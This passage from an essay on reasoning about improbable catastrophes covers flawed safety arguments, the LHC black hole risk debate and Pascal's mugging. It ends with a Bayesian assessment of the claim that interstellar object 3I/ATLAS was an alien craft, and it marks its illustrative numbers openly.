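They can also lead people to dismiss a real danger. Hansson counts two outcomes as equally plausible when nobody can tell which is more plausible, so where everyone is ignorant, an invented benefit can cancel a genuine warning. Suppose someone in 1930 had warned that the new chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants might damage the upper atmosphere. A manufacturer could have replied that they might just as well protect it, and nobody knew enough to prefer either guess. The hole in the ozone layer later showed that the warning would have been right. When the stakes are high, not knowing which of two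 possibilities is more plausible is a reason for research.

### When the argument for a low risk may be wrong

Experts can sometimes calculate that a disaster is extremely improbable, which seems to take the matter beyond mere possibility. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of the disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

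$$P(X) = P(X|A)\,P(A) + P(X|\text{not-}A)\,P(\text{not-}A)$$

Suppose engineers calculate a risk of one in a billion. Their argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is one in 10,000. The total is

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.01 \times 10^{-7}$$

The total probability is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the engineers' figure, and about 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change the total. The engineers would do better to have someone else check their reasoning.

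The correction is negligible for ordinary risks, because a small chance of error makes little difference to a risk of 10%. But if an estimate of one in a billion is mistaken, the true risk is probably higher rather than lower, because nearly all other possible values are above it.

Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws in the theory, the model and the calculation:

- Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody knew of radioactivity, which heats it from within.
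- The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction of lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.
- NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Ord and colleagues cite a rough estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on serious error because many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics papers may well be more reliable than biomedical ones.

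The hardest number to estimate is the risk of disaster if the argument for safety is flawed. Without the argument, people are back where they were before they heard it, and in many cases they already had good reason to think the disaster improbable. No one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but nobody should worry about it. Ord and colleagues give two reasons: there is no plausible way for it to happen, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal. The second reason is in effect Hansson's test of alternative causes.

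A second argument for safety reduces the danger from flaws in the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. In the example above, the risk from flaws would drop from one in 10 million to one in 10 billion. But arguments that share an assumption can fail together, so the improvement is usually smaller.

Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven would make strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. One safety calculation put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The calculation had about 30 steps, so if each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

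In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument. It relied on the Earth's long survival, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, even if most planets are destroyed. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion was still correct.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

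Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up in 2008, some critics feared that it would make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In ordinary general relativity, gravity between particles is far too weak to make a black hole at the LHC's energies. In some speculative theories, extra dimensions of space make gravity much stronger at very short distances. According to *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (Plaga 2008), such theories allowed the LHC to make up to about one black hole per second.

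Physicists expected any such black hole to vanish at once by emitting the radiation that Stephen Hawking predicted. But nobody had observed that radiation, so a critic could say that no established fact ruled out a stable black hole. Physicists at CERN, which runs the LHC, looked for evidence of safety instead of telling the critics to prove the danger.

The simplest evidence came from cosmic rays, fast particles from space. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy had struck the Earth since it formed. The LHC's two largest experiments expected about 10^17 collisions each, so the Earth had already undergone the equivalent of the whole programme about 100,000 times, and the Sun about a billion times. This comparison applies the test of alternative causes with numbers,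 by setting the danger with the LHC against the danger without it.

The physicists themselves examined a gap in this comparison. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so anything the collision produces keeps moving at almost the speed of light. In the LHC, two beams collide head-on, so some products could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap them. An electrically charged black hole from a cosmic ray would still stop inside the Earth or, if it was heavy, inside the Sun, but a neutral one would pass straight through both. The Earth therefore has a detection rate close to zero for neutral black holes, and we can learn almost nothing about them from its survival.

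In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano therefore looked for denser objects. Heavy white dwarfs, which are the remains of stars, are more than a million times as dense as rock, enough to stop even a neutral black hole. Wherever they were uncertain, they made the pessimistic assumption, so that in their calculations black holes grew as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a star.

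Whether a black hole could harm the Earth depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger, extra-dimensional form to its ordinary one. If it changes below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to harm the Earth. If it changes above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can see. The two ranges overlap, so the survival of these white dwarfs rules out every value that would threaten the Earth. In one of the worst cases, a white dwarf as heavy as the Sun would last at most a few thousand years, yet some are over a billion years old.

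For the LHC to destroy the Earth in this way, all of the following would have to be true:

1. Gravity becomes strong enough at the LHC's energies for collisions to make black holes.
2. Black holes do not evaporate, contrary to Hawking's prediction and to more general arguments from quantum mechanics.
3. They lose their electric charge anyway, although the process that would remove it relies on much the same physics as evaporation.
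4. Gravity keeps its extra-dimensional strength out to more than about 20 nanometres.
5. Something is wrong with the evidence from white dwarfs. Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide a further check under most assumptions about cosmic rays.

### What the critics said

Plaga proposed a black hole that radiates very weakly while it is small and strongly once it has grown. Inside the Earth, its power would settle at about 5 × 10^16 watts, some 1,300 times the planet's natural heat flow. Inside a white dwarf, the extra heat would be only about one ten-thousandth of what the star already gives off, so astronomers would not notice it. If Plaga was right, the survival of white dwarfs was not evidence against this danger.

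Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, replied that Plaga had overestimated the power by a factor of 10^23. Plaga had assumed one radius but used a formula that holds only for a far smaller black hole of the same mass, which would radiate more. With the assumed radius, the output is about a tenth of a microwatt. Casadio, Fabi and Harms (2009), in *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario*, also argued against catastrophic growth, finding that the black holes either shrink from the start or grow briefly and then evaporate. Plaga had taken the model from earlier work by two of them.

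Plaga attributed the disagreement to different initial assumptions. That does not answer the objection about the power, because Plaga's scenario assumes at the start that the radiation is weaker than usual, yet ends with radiation that is enormously stronger.

Plaga's other objection is harder to dismiss. Giddings and Mangano considered only black holes at least three times heavier than the mass at which quantum gravity takes over, because nobody can reliably describe lighter ones. Plaga pointed out that the LHC might make lighter ones too, and that these might pass through white dwarfs without stopping. This is a gap in the safety argument, but it concerns an unknown kind of object, which would still have to be stable, neutral and able to grow quickly in the Earth to be dangerous.

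*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, criticises how CERN presented its evidence. A 2003 safety report relied on black holes evaporating, while the 2008 report relied on cosmic rays but claimed to follow on from the earlier one. The detailed argument ultimately rested on eight white dwarfs, but the official report made broader claims, and a CERN committee called it "proof". These complaints about the presentation are fair. The evidence would be sufficient with just one old white dwarf that dangerous black holes should have destroyed, if astronomers had measured it correctly. Having eight guards against errors such as a wrong mass, which another study had suggested for one of them.

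Ord and colleagues accepted that the three lines of defence (evaporation, charge and dense stars) were much stronger together than separately, but they did not think the safety report should settle the question. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the argument for its safety had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then with 6.5 billion people at risk, the probability of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume the probability was that low without a substantive argument.

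But there was a substantive argument, because most flaws would leave some of the defences intact. Suppose the flaw is in the white dwarf evidence, and the first four conditions in the list above have probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10 and 1 in 10, each given the ones before it. The probability of disaster is then one in 10 million. These numbers are guesses, but their product would have to be 15,000 times higher to reach 0.15%. The chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw must use the same meaning of "flawed". If it means that every defence fails at once, the risk given a flaw is much higher, but one in 10,000 is then far too high for the chance of a flaw.

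Ord and colleagues' argument is stronger against the most extreme probability estimates. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability for a black hole disaster, but Mangano gave a figure of less than 10^-40 at Oxford. Nobody's overall credence should be that low, because the chance of an unnoticed mistake is far greater.

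The LHC then ran without destroying anything until CERN shut it down in June 2026 for an upgrade. It should restart in 2030 (Conover, 2026, *CERN shutters the Large Hadron Collider for a major transformation*). Its safe operation does not show whose estimate was better, because survival was almost certain whether the risk was one in 10 million or one in 10^40. The searches for black holes are more informative. Using data from 13 TeV collisions, the CMS Collaboration (2026), in *A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons*, excluded black holes lighter than 8.4 to 11.4 TeV, depending on the model of large extra dimensions. This counts against the first condition, which everything else depended on.

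A more powerful collider needs its own analysis because it could make heavier black holes. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, carried one out for a proposed 100 TeV collider.

### Pascal's mugging

The stakes at the LHC were enormous but fixed. A different problem arises if someone can raise the stakes at will. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who stops Blaise Pascal but has forgotten his gun. The mugger instead promises to use magic powers to reward Pascal the next day if he hands over his wallet.

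Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day, and thinks that 2,000 happy days are exactly 2,000 times as good as one. He puts the probability that the mugger has the powers and will keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16). The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days. The expected reward is 10^18 × 10^-16, or 100 happy days, in exchange for money he values at one. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

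Nobody can refute the mugger's claim, and under the principle of regularity Pascal cannot give it a probability of zero. However small a probability he gives, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make up for it. For anyone who reasons this way, the wildest unrefuted claim will outweigh ordinary costs and benefits in every decision. All the numbers are finite, so the problem does not depend on the paradoxes of infinity that affect Pascal's wager about God.

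EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's original version, in which the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that threats are the easier case, because people can commit in advance to ignoring all blackmail, which leaves muggers nothing to gain by threatening them. Such a commitment does not help against Bostrom's mugger, who offers a reward.

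One reply is that a claim should become less probable as its stakes rise. Pascal reasons this way at first. He gives a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger would repay him ten times the contents of his wallet, and a much lower chance for 2,000 times, since the mugger probably doesn't have that much money. He may go wrong later, when he states a single probability for *any* promise before hearing how large it is.

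Assigning lower probabilities to larger promises defeats the mugger only if the probability falls at least as fast as the stakes rise. If it falls only tenfold each time the reward grows a hundredfold, the mugger still wins by promising more. The economist Robin Hanson suggested why it should fall fast enough. If one person's choice decides the fate of N others, at most about one person in N can be in that position, so anyone who seems to be in it should start with odds of about 1 to N that they really are. The Wikipedia article *Pascal's mugging* calls this reduction in probability a leverage penalty. It also reports Yudkowsky's objection that the penalty could make people ignore such claims when they are probable enough to deserve action.

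If a decision affects 10^50 future people, overcoming the penalty takes about 166 bits of evidence, as much as correctly predicting 166 coin tosses in a row. Someone who really could affect that many people might never believe it. Hanson's reason also fits Bostrom's version poorly, because the days at stake there are Pascal's own, and there is no large group of other people among whom his position would be unusual.

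Another reply is to ignore every probability below some cut-off, such as one in a billion. This rule lets us refuse the mugger, and people probably do something like it in daily life. But whether a risk falls below the cut-off depends on how people divide it up. Suppose a reactor has a one in 10 million chance of a serious accident, which could happen in a thousand equally likely ways. Each way has a probability of one in 10 billion, so engineers who considered them one at a time would ignore them all.

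A higher cut-off ignores too much. With 8 billion people alive, a one in 10 million chance of destroying the Earth amounts to 800 expected deaths, but a cut-off of one in a million would ignore it. An EA Forum post also points out that people do not regard voting as a Pascal's mugging, although a single vote is very unlikely to decide an election. Any particular cut-off is also arbitrary, and a slight change in the evidence can move a danger across it, from being ignored to outweighing everything else.

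The reply closest to Hansson's test of alternative effects is that opposite possibilities cancel each other out. For example, some other being might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days if he *keeps* his wallet. Nobody has refuted that either, and if it is exactly as probable as the mugger's claim, Pascal should consider only the money.

The cancelling has to be almost perfect, however. Bostrom's mugger says that the promise must count at least a little in favour of its own truth. Suppose it makes the mugger's claim just 1% more probable than the opposite claim. The difference in probability is then 10^-18, so the promised 10^18 happy days have an expected value of one happy day, exactly what the wallet is worth. A promise ten times as large would make handing over the wallet worthwhile. To resist, Pascal would need a reason to think that the promise is either no evidence or evidence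 of fraud. The second is quite plausible, since people who want a stranger's wallet often make false promises.

Pascal could also give up the assumption that value grows without limit. If no reward could be worth more than a million happy days to him, the mugger's offer has an expected value of at most one ten-billionth of a happy day. But a similar limit on the value of other people's lives would imply that, once enough people were safe, saving a million more would hardly matter.

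The original mugging is easy to dismiss because the mugger claims magical powers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint in a pub, and appeals instead to plausible facts about how many people may live in the future and to the minute chance that an everyday action affects them all. The reply that the possible benefits and harms cancel out works better here, because buying a stranger a drink seems as likely to harm the distant future as to help it. But the reply fails once someone has even slight evidence that one choice is better for the future than another, because the number of future people then gives that evidence great weight, just as the size of the promised reward did for the original mugger's word.

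## A worked assessment of the claim that 3I/ATLAS was an alien craft

On 1 July 2025 the ATLAS survey telescope in Chile found an object moving too fast for the Sun's gravity to hold. Astronomers named it 3I/ATLAS because it was the third interstellar object (one from outside the Solar System) that they had seen. Two weeks later Adam Hibberd, Adam Crowl and the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb posted a paper asking whether it might be an alien spacecraft. No known law forbids this, and most of the evidence is now available, so we can apply every step of the argument to this case.

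Some of the numbers needed for this assessment have no source. A dagger (†) marks these numbers, which are illustrative, as is anything calculated from them.

### What the paper claimed

In *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?*, Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2025) state the hypothesis that the object is a technological artefact with active intelligence. They say they don't necessarily believe it, call the paper "largely a pedagogical exercise", and expect the object to be natural, probably a comet.

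The paper also develops narrower versions of this claim. In one, the craft brakes while hidden behind the Sun, then it or a probe reaches Earth between 21 November and 5 December 2025. In another, the object is a hollow graphene ball 10 km in radius with a mass of at most 1,160 tonnes, so light that the pressure of sunlight could steer it to Jupiter. Steering it there would take an acceleration, on top of gravity, of about 1.2 millimetres per second squared at the Earth's distance from the Sun.

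In July 2025 the broad claim was logically, physically and epistemically possible.

### Looking for obstacles

Humans have already sent two craft, Voyager 1 and Voyager 2, into interstellar space, so no law of nature forbids such travel. The distances are a practical difficulty. At about 60 km/s, the speed of 3I/ATLAS before the Sun's gravity accelerated it, crossing one light year takes about 5,000 years. But the laws of nature allow alien craft whether or not 3I/ATLAS was one, so, as with Russell's teapot, the fact that no law forbids it doesn't support the claim.

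Measurements count against the narrower versions. In March 2026 Loeb estimated the object's mass at about a billion tonnes, nearly a million times too heavy for the graphene ball. Others put it at tens of millions of tonnes, which is still far too heavy. The measured acceleration was hundreds of times smaller than the trip to Jupiter required. *Systematic and Statistical Uncertainties in the Non-Gravitational Acceleration of 3I/ATLAS* (Spada, Królikowska and Dones, 2026) models this acceleration as the push from gas escaping the surface, as in ordinary comets.

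Nothing arrived at Earth in the predicted fortnight. The object made its closest approach on 19 December, at 270 million km, which is further than the Sun. IFLScience quotes Loeb as saying that it "did not maneuver or display any unusual activity" and was most likely natural.

None of this rules out the broad claim, because a craft might have no interest in Earth and need not be a sail. But the claim's probability must still fall by the share that came from the failed versions.

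### Choosing a prior

Before 3I/ATLAS, astronomers had found two interstellar objects, 'Oumuamua in 2017 and the comet Borisov in 2019. According to *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025), no credible evidence suggests that any of the three is artificial.

The two earlier interstellar objects, both natural, are too small a sample to set a prior. Laplace's rule of succession would give the third a one in four chance of being a craft, but only because the rule starts by treating craft and comets as equally likely. Thousands of comets from our Solar System have turned out to be natural, and no one has confirmed an alien craft.

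The prior can be expressed as a rate of visits. Telescopes found three interstellar objects in eight years, or one every 2.7 years. A prior of 1 in 1,000† therefore implies that a craft bright enough to notice passes through about once in 2,700 years, and a prior of 1 in a million† implies one in 2.7 million years. Astronomers have been able to find such objects for less than a decade, so their observations don't distinguish these two rates. Someone who thinks civilisations are common and like to explore could defend the higher rate, and someone who thinks they are rare could defend the lower rate or a much lower one still.

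Some questions about the same object have better priors. *From a Different Star* (2025) examines whether 3I/ATLAS shares an origin with either of the two earlier interstellar objects. It uses a prior of 1%, near the top of the range from models of how star clusters shed comets, and finds that the probability is below 1.4% given the object's velocity. No comparable model exists for estimating the prior probability that an object is an alien craft.

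### The anomalies, one at a time

Three of the paper's nine considerations add nothing to its case. One is that a craft needs the least thrust to stay near the Sun if it brakes at perihelion, its closest point to the Sun, but that is true of every orbit. The other two are that the object would need little thrust to reach Jupiter and little to reach Mars. Both follow from its passing close to those planets, which is already on the list.

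Two more anomalies depended on the limited data available in July. One was the object's size. If all the light came from a solid, dark surface, the object was about 20 km across, and *The Loeb Scale* (2025) argues that astronomers should have found a million smaller objects before one that big. But a comet has a coma, a cloud of gas and dust that reflects far more light than its solid nucleus. In July, Loeb offered a coma as one of two explanations in *Comment on "Discovery and Preliminary Characterization of a Third Interstellar Object"* (2025), and calculated that the nucleus would then have a radius of at most about 0.6 km. In September, Loeb's team was still arguing for a nucleus at least 5 km wide with a mass of 33 billion tons, as The Debrief reported. Hubble Space Telescope images later gave a diameter of 1.2 km, according to *The evolution of exocomets and their source populations*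 (2026). That is a radius of 0.6 km, so the size is no longer an anomaly.

The other was the lack of any sign of gas. *Assessing interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS with the 10.4 m Gran Telescopio Canarias* (2025) had already found a dust coma about 26,000 km across, and notes that comets at more than four times the Earth's distance from the Sun normally show no gas in visible light. Darryl Seligman, who led the first published study of the object, gave the same explanation at the time. In August the James Webb Space Telescope found carbon dioxide, carbon monoxide and water.

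The remaining four concern the path. The orbit lies within 5° of the ecliptic, the plane of the Earth's orbit, but the object travels in the opposite direction to the Earth. The paper puts the chance of this at 0.2%. So many people queried the figure that Hibberd (2025) explained it in *3I/ATLAS in Plane Language*. The arithmetic is correct, but it counts only backward orbits. The paper notes that a forward orbit would have made it much easier for us to send a mission to the object, and someone could have read that as an invitation. Counting both directions doubles the chance to 0.4%.

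The paper's most striking figure is a 0.005% probability that the object would pass so close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter by chance. At its closest approach to each planet, the object was about 10° from Venus, 7° from Mars and 4° from Jupiter, measured in degrees around the Sun. A planet at a random point in its orbit is within X degrees of the object with probability 2X/360, which gives 5.5%, 4.0% and 2.2%. The product of these is 0.005%.

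But nobody had named those three planets beforehand, and 3I/ATLAS passed Venus at about 250 times the distance to the Moon, which is not close. If all eight planets were at random points, the chance that at least three would fall within 10° is about 0.8%, or 160 times the paper's figure.

The object also reached perihelion on the far side of the Sun from the Earth, which the paper gives a 7% chance and interprets as a way to hide. A perihelion on our side could equally have been interpreted as a way to observe us. The object wasn't well hidden either, since solar observatories and spacecraft at Mars photographed it that month. It also approached from the direction of the galaxy's crowded centre, where telescopes have trouble spotting a faint moving object.

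### Anomalies chosen after the fact

IBTimes UK's *3I/ATLAS Shock* reports that Loeb's list of anomalies grew from eight on 29 October 2025 to 15 some weeks later. IBTimes UK's *What If 3I/ATLAS Is AI/ATLAS?* counts 18 in January, and by March the title of one of Loeb's essays referred to "22 Mysterious Anomalies".

We should expect a close study of almost anything to produce a long list of anomalies. If astronomers check 440† features of an ordinary comet and call a feature anomalous when it has less than a 5%† chance, they will find 22 anomalies on average. This can't be the whole explanation, because several of Loeb's anomalies have much smaller probabilities, but those probabilities depend on choices made after seeing the data. For example, New Space Economy's *3I/ATLAS Anomalies* (2025) gives a probability of 0.00004 that the object would pass Jupiter almost exactly at the edge of the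 region where the planet can hold moons. It passed 53.6 million km from Jupiter, and the edge was at 53.5 million km. With eight planets, dozens of large moons and several special distances for each, a close match somewhere was much more likely than this particular one.

Multiplying such figures makes matters worse. IBTimes UK's *Avi Loeb Calculates 3I/ATLAS is One in 100 Million Chance* describes how Loeb combined a probability below 0.0005% for the size with 0.2% for the orbit. The first figure was based on a width of more than 10 km, but the object was smaller. Even with correct inputs, the product is only the probability that a natural object would have these features. If we record any ordinary comet's direction, tilt and date of perihelion finely enough that each reading has a 1% chance, the combination has a one-in-a-million chance.

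The strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable the features are if the object is a craft than if it is natural. When people choose an anomaly afterwards, its probability for a natural object doesn't change, but usually nobody had predicted what a craft would do. Suppose that 50† different kinds of path would each have struck people as suspicious. Without an earlier reason to expect one of them, a craft has about a 2%† chance of taking any particular one. A natural object has a 0.2% chance of having the backward orbit in the ecliptic, so the likelihood ratio is 10. That is evidence for a craft, but far weaker than the 500 to 1 that people might read into the paper's figure.

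In the title of a December 2025 essay, Loeb asked whether we should pay attention to anomalies that nobody forecast. We should, because scientists would otherwise miss most surprises. But such an anomaly is mainly a reason to make a forecast about the next object.

Many of the later anomalies concern what the object is made of, and a comet from another star is likely to differ in composition from ours. *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (2026) says that the object's unusual isotopes (variants of an element with different masses) fit formation somewhere cold and distant. CBS News' *Interstellar comet that zoomed past Earth could be oldest and coldest object* reports that astronomers think it may be the oldest and coldest object seen in the Solar System. Loeb also emphasised the presence of nickel vapour without iron. Comets from our own system give off nickel too, and *Origin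 and evolution of NiI and FeI in the coma* (Hutsemékers, Manfroid and colleagues, 2026) has since traced both metals in the coma.

### The radio searches

A craft might send radio signals, but none of the several teams that listened for them found a credible one. Sheikh, Garcia Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS*, used the Allen Telescope Array in California, and others used MeerKAT in South Africa. *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (2025) describes a search that could have detected a 100-milliwatt transmitter, about as powerful as a home Wi-Fi router. Li, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST*, used the 500-metre dish in China on four dates between October and January, and ruled out transmitters above about 3 milliwatts.

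These searches are very sensitive, but they could only detect a craft that was transmitting towards the Earth while a telescope was listening. *Periodic Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) points out that a transmitter need not stay on, and so looks for repeating pulses as well. A craft that was trying to hide, as Hibberd and colleagues imagined, would send nothing towards us, so radio silence is almost no evidence against that version. The silence does strengthen the case for a natural object, as Wall (2026) says in *Interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS is not an alien spacecraft*, but much less than the object's gas and size do.

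### The sum

The table gives each piece of evidence a probability under both hypotheses. The first five rows were available in July 2025.

| Evidence | Chance if natural | Chance if a craft | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward orbit within 5° of the ecliptic | 0.2% | 2%† | 10 |
| Three planets within 10° | 0.8% | 2.4%† | 3 |
| Perihelion behind the Sun | 7% | 14%† | 2 |
| Approach from a crowded part of the sky | 25%† | 50%† | 2 |
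| Dust coma | 50%† | 5%† | 0.1 |
| Gases and nucleus size typical of a comet | 100%† | 10%† | 0.1 |
| No manoeuvre and no arrival | 100%† | 50%† | 0.5 |
| No radio signal | 100%† | 80%† | 0.8 |
| All the anomalies added after July | 20%† | 100%† | 5 |

The 50% for a dust coma reflects the two earlier visitors, since Borisov had one and 'Oumuamua didn't. The 5% and 10% for a craft allow for a disguise. Hibberd and colleagues mention Stanislaw Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which a spacecraft has an artificial crust and gives off gas to pass as a comet. Loeb was correct when he wrote in August 2025 that shedding dust did not prove the object was a comet, but a craft that sheds dust is less probable than a craft of any kind.

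The values in the July rows multiply to 12, those in the later rows to 0.2, and all nine to 2.4. Multiplying them assumes that the rows are independent, which is roughly true at best.

| Prior | After the evidence of July 2025 | After all the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000† | 1 in 84 | 1 in 420 |
| 1 in a million† | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 420,000 |

The two results are still a factor of 1,000 apart because both people multiplied their odds by the same number, but both put the probability that the object is natural above 99.7%. They would still agree that it is natural if the evidence were more favorable to a craft. For example, if a craft had a 20%† chance of choosing that orbit, the final figures would be 1 in 43 and 1 in 42,000.

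A bad likelihood ratio can distort the conclusion far more than a bad prior. Someone might take Loeb's one in 100 million as the probability of the evidence if the object was natural, and assume that a craft was certain to produce that evidence. They would then be 99.999% sure it was a craft if they started from the first prior, and 99% sure if they started from the second.

Starlust's *Harvard astronomer says 8 key anomalies suggest comet 3I/ATLAS* reports that Loeb put the chance of alien technology at 30%. Reaching 30% from a prior of 1 in 1,000 takes a likelihood ratio of about 430, and from a prior of 1 in a million, about 430,000. Loeb either started with a much higher prior, which would mean that alien craft pass through the solar system quite often, or gave the anomalies far more weight than the table does.

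### Who had to show what

An alien craft was the less probable explanation under either prior, so its defenders had the burden of proof throughout. Hibberd and colleagues accepted part of that burden by naming dates on which the intercept version of their hypothesis could be shown to be wrong, which many defenders of hard-to-test hypotheses never do.

Astronomers who said the object was a comet also had a burden of proof, and they met it with the coma observed in July, the gases detected in August and the size of the nucleus. BGR's *New Studies Can Explain Why Comet 3I/Atlas Isn't An Alien (Probably)* quotes the physicist Marshall Eubanks, who called the results "pretty typical of ordinary comets". The astronomers did not also have to explain all 22 anomalies, just as a sceptic does not have to explain every UFO sighting.

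Loeb has stressed that "most likely" natural is not the same as certainly natural. Nearly everything astronomers believe is uncertain in this way, and that does not shift the burden of proof to anyone else. Loeb's rank of 4 for the object on the Loeb Scale does not shift it either. The scale ranks interstellar objects by how anomalous they are, with the ordinary comet Borisov at 0. *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* says that these ranks are not probabilities of artificial origin.

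News reports often ignored the distinction. The subheading of IBTimes UK's *3I/ATLAS Update* said that Loeb had evidence the object was "likely artificial", but the same outlet's *3I/ATLAS Object Likely a Natural Comet, Says Harvard's Avi Loeb* quotes him as having called it most likely a natural comet all along.

### Loeb's case for asking

Loeb's argument for raising the question is stronger than the case that 3I/ATLAS was a craft. Telescopes can observe an interstellar object for only a few months, so astronomers who wait for strong evidence before considering an unlikely explanation may lose the chance to test it. A craft would matter so much that even a small probability deserves attention. According to Primetimer, the Loeb Scale follows intelligence agencies in allowing for unlikely events with a large impact. The paper's orbital calculations can also be reused for later objects. *Is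 Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Tech?* (2025) adds that Carl Sagan asked for extraordinary proof of extraordinary claims, but never said that people couldn't discuss them without it.

All of this supports investigating the question, and the team at Green Bank agreed. They saw no evidence that any interstellar object was artificial, but thought a thorough study was worthwhile because so few of these objects are known and an alien probe is plausible.

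The defence doesn't cover how Loeb presented the evidence. Critics complained that the paper distracted from other scientists' work, and the astronomer Samantha Lawler said that its evidence was "absolutely not extraordinary". Multiplying probabilities chosen after the fact made the evidence look stronger than it was. The claim also distressed at least one member of the public, quoted by IFLScience, who feared "a truly apocalyptic scenario".

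### What the small probability justified

Suppose that finding an alien craft would be worth $1 trillion† and that a radio search is the only way to find it. A search costing $100,000† is then worthwhile if the probability of a craft is above 1 in 10 million. In July 2025 the probability was above that threshold on both priors, so the searches made sense even to someone who was almost sure they would find nothing. Most of the other observations didn't need this justification, because astronomers wanted to study a comet from another star anyway.

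The choice of prior matters for more expensive actions. *Intercepting 3I/ATLAS at Closest Approach to Jupiter with the Juno spacecraft* (2025) proposed sending NASA's Jupiter probe to meet the object. If giving up Juno's remaining work would have cost $100 million†, the threshold probability for going is 1 in 10,000. With July's evidence, the first prior gives 1 in 84, which is above the threshold, and the second gives 1 in 83,000, which is below it. That assumes Juno could have made the trip, but it was short of fuel and had engine trouble. A 1%† chance of success would raise the threshold to about 1 in 100, which the probability from the first prior only just exceeds.

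Nothing justified preparing for an attack. Hibberd and colleagues gave the possible danger to humanity as a reason for writing their paper, but conceded that defensive measures "might prove futile". A measure that wouldn't work isn't worth taking, however large the disaster it is meant to prevent.

The easiest useful step is to write down now what would count as evidence of an alien craft next time. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should find many more interstellar objects over the coming decade, and in April 2026 Loeb asked NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, to intercept the next one. Anyone who thinks that alien craft prefer backward orbits in the ecliptic can say so before it arrives. They would also need to say how often craft take such orbits, because if Rubin finds 50† natural objects, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will have such an orbit by luck.
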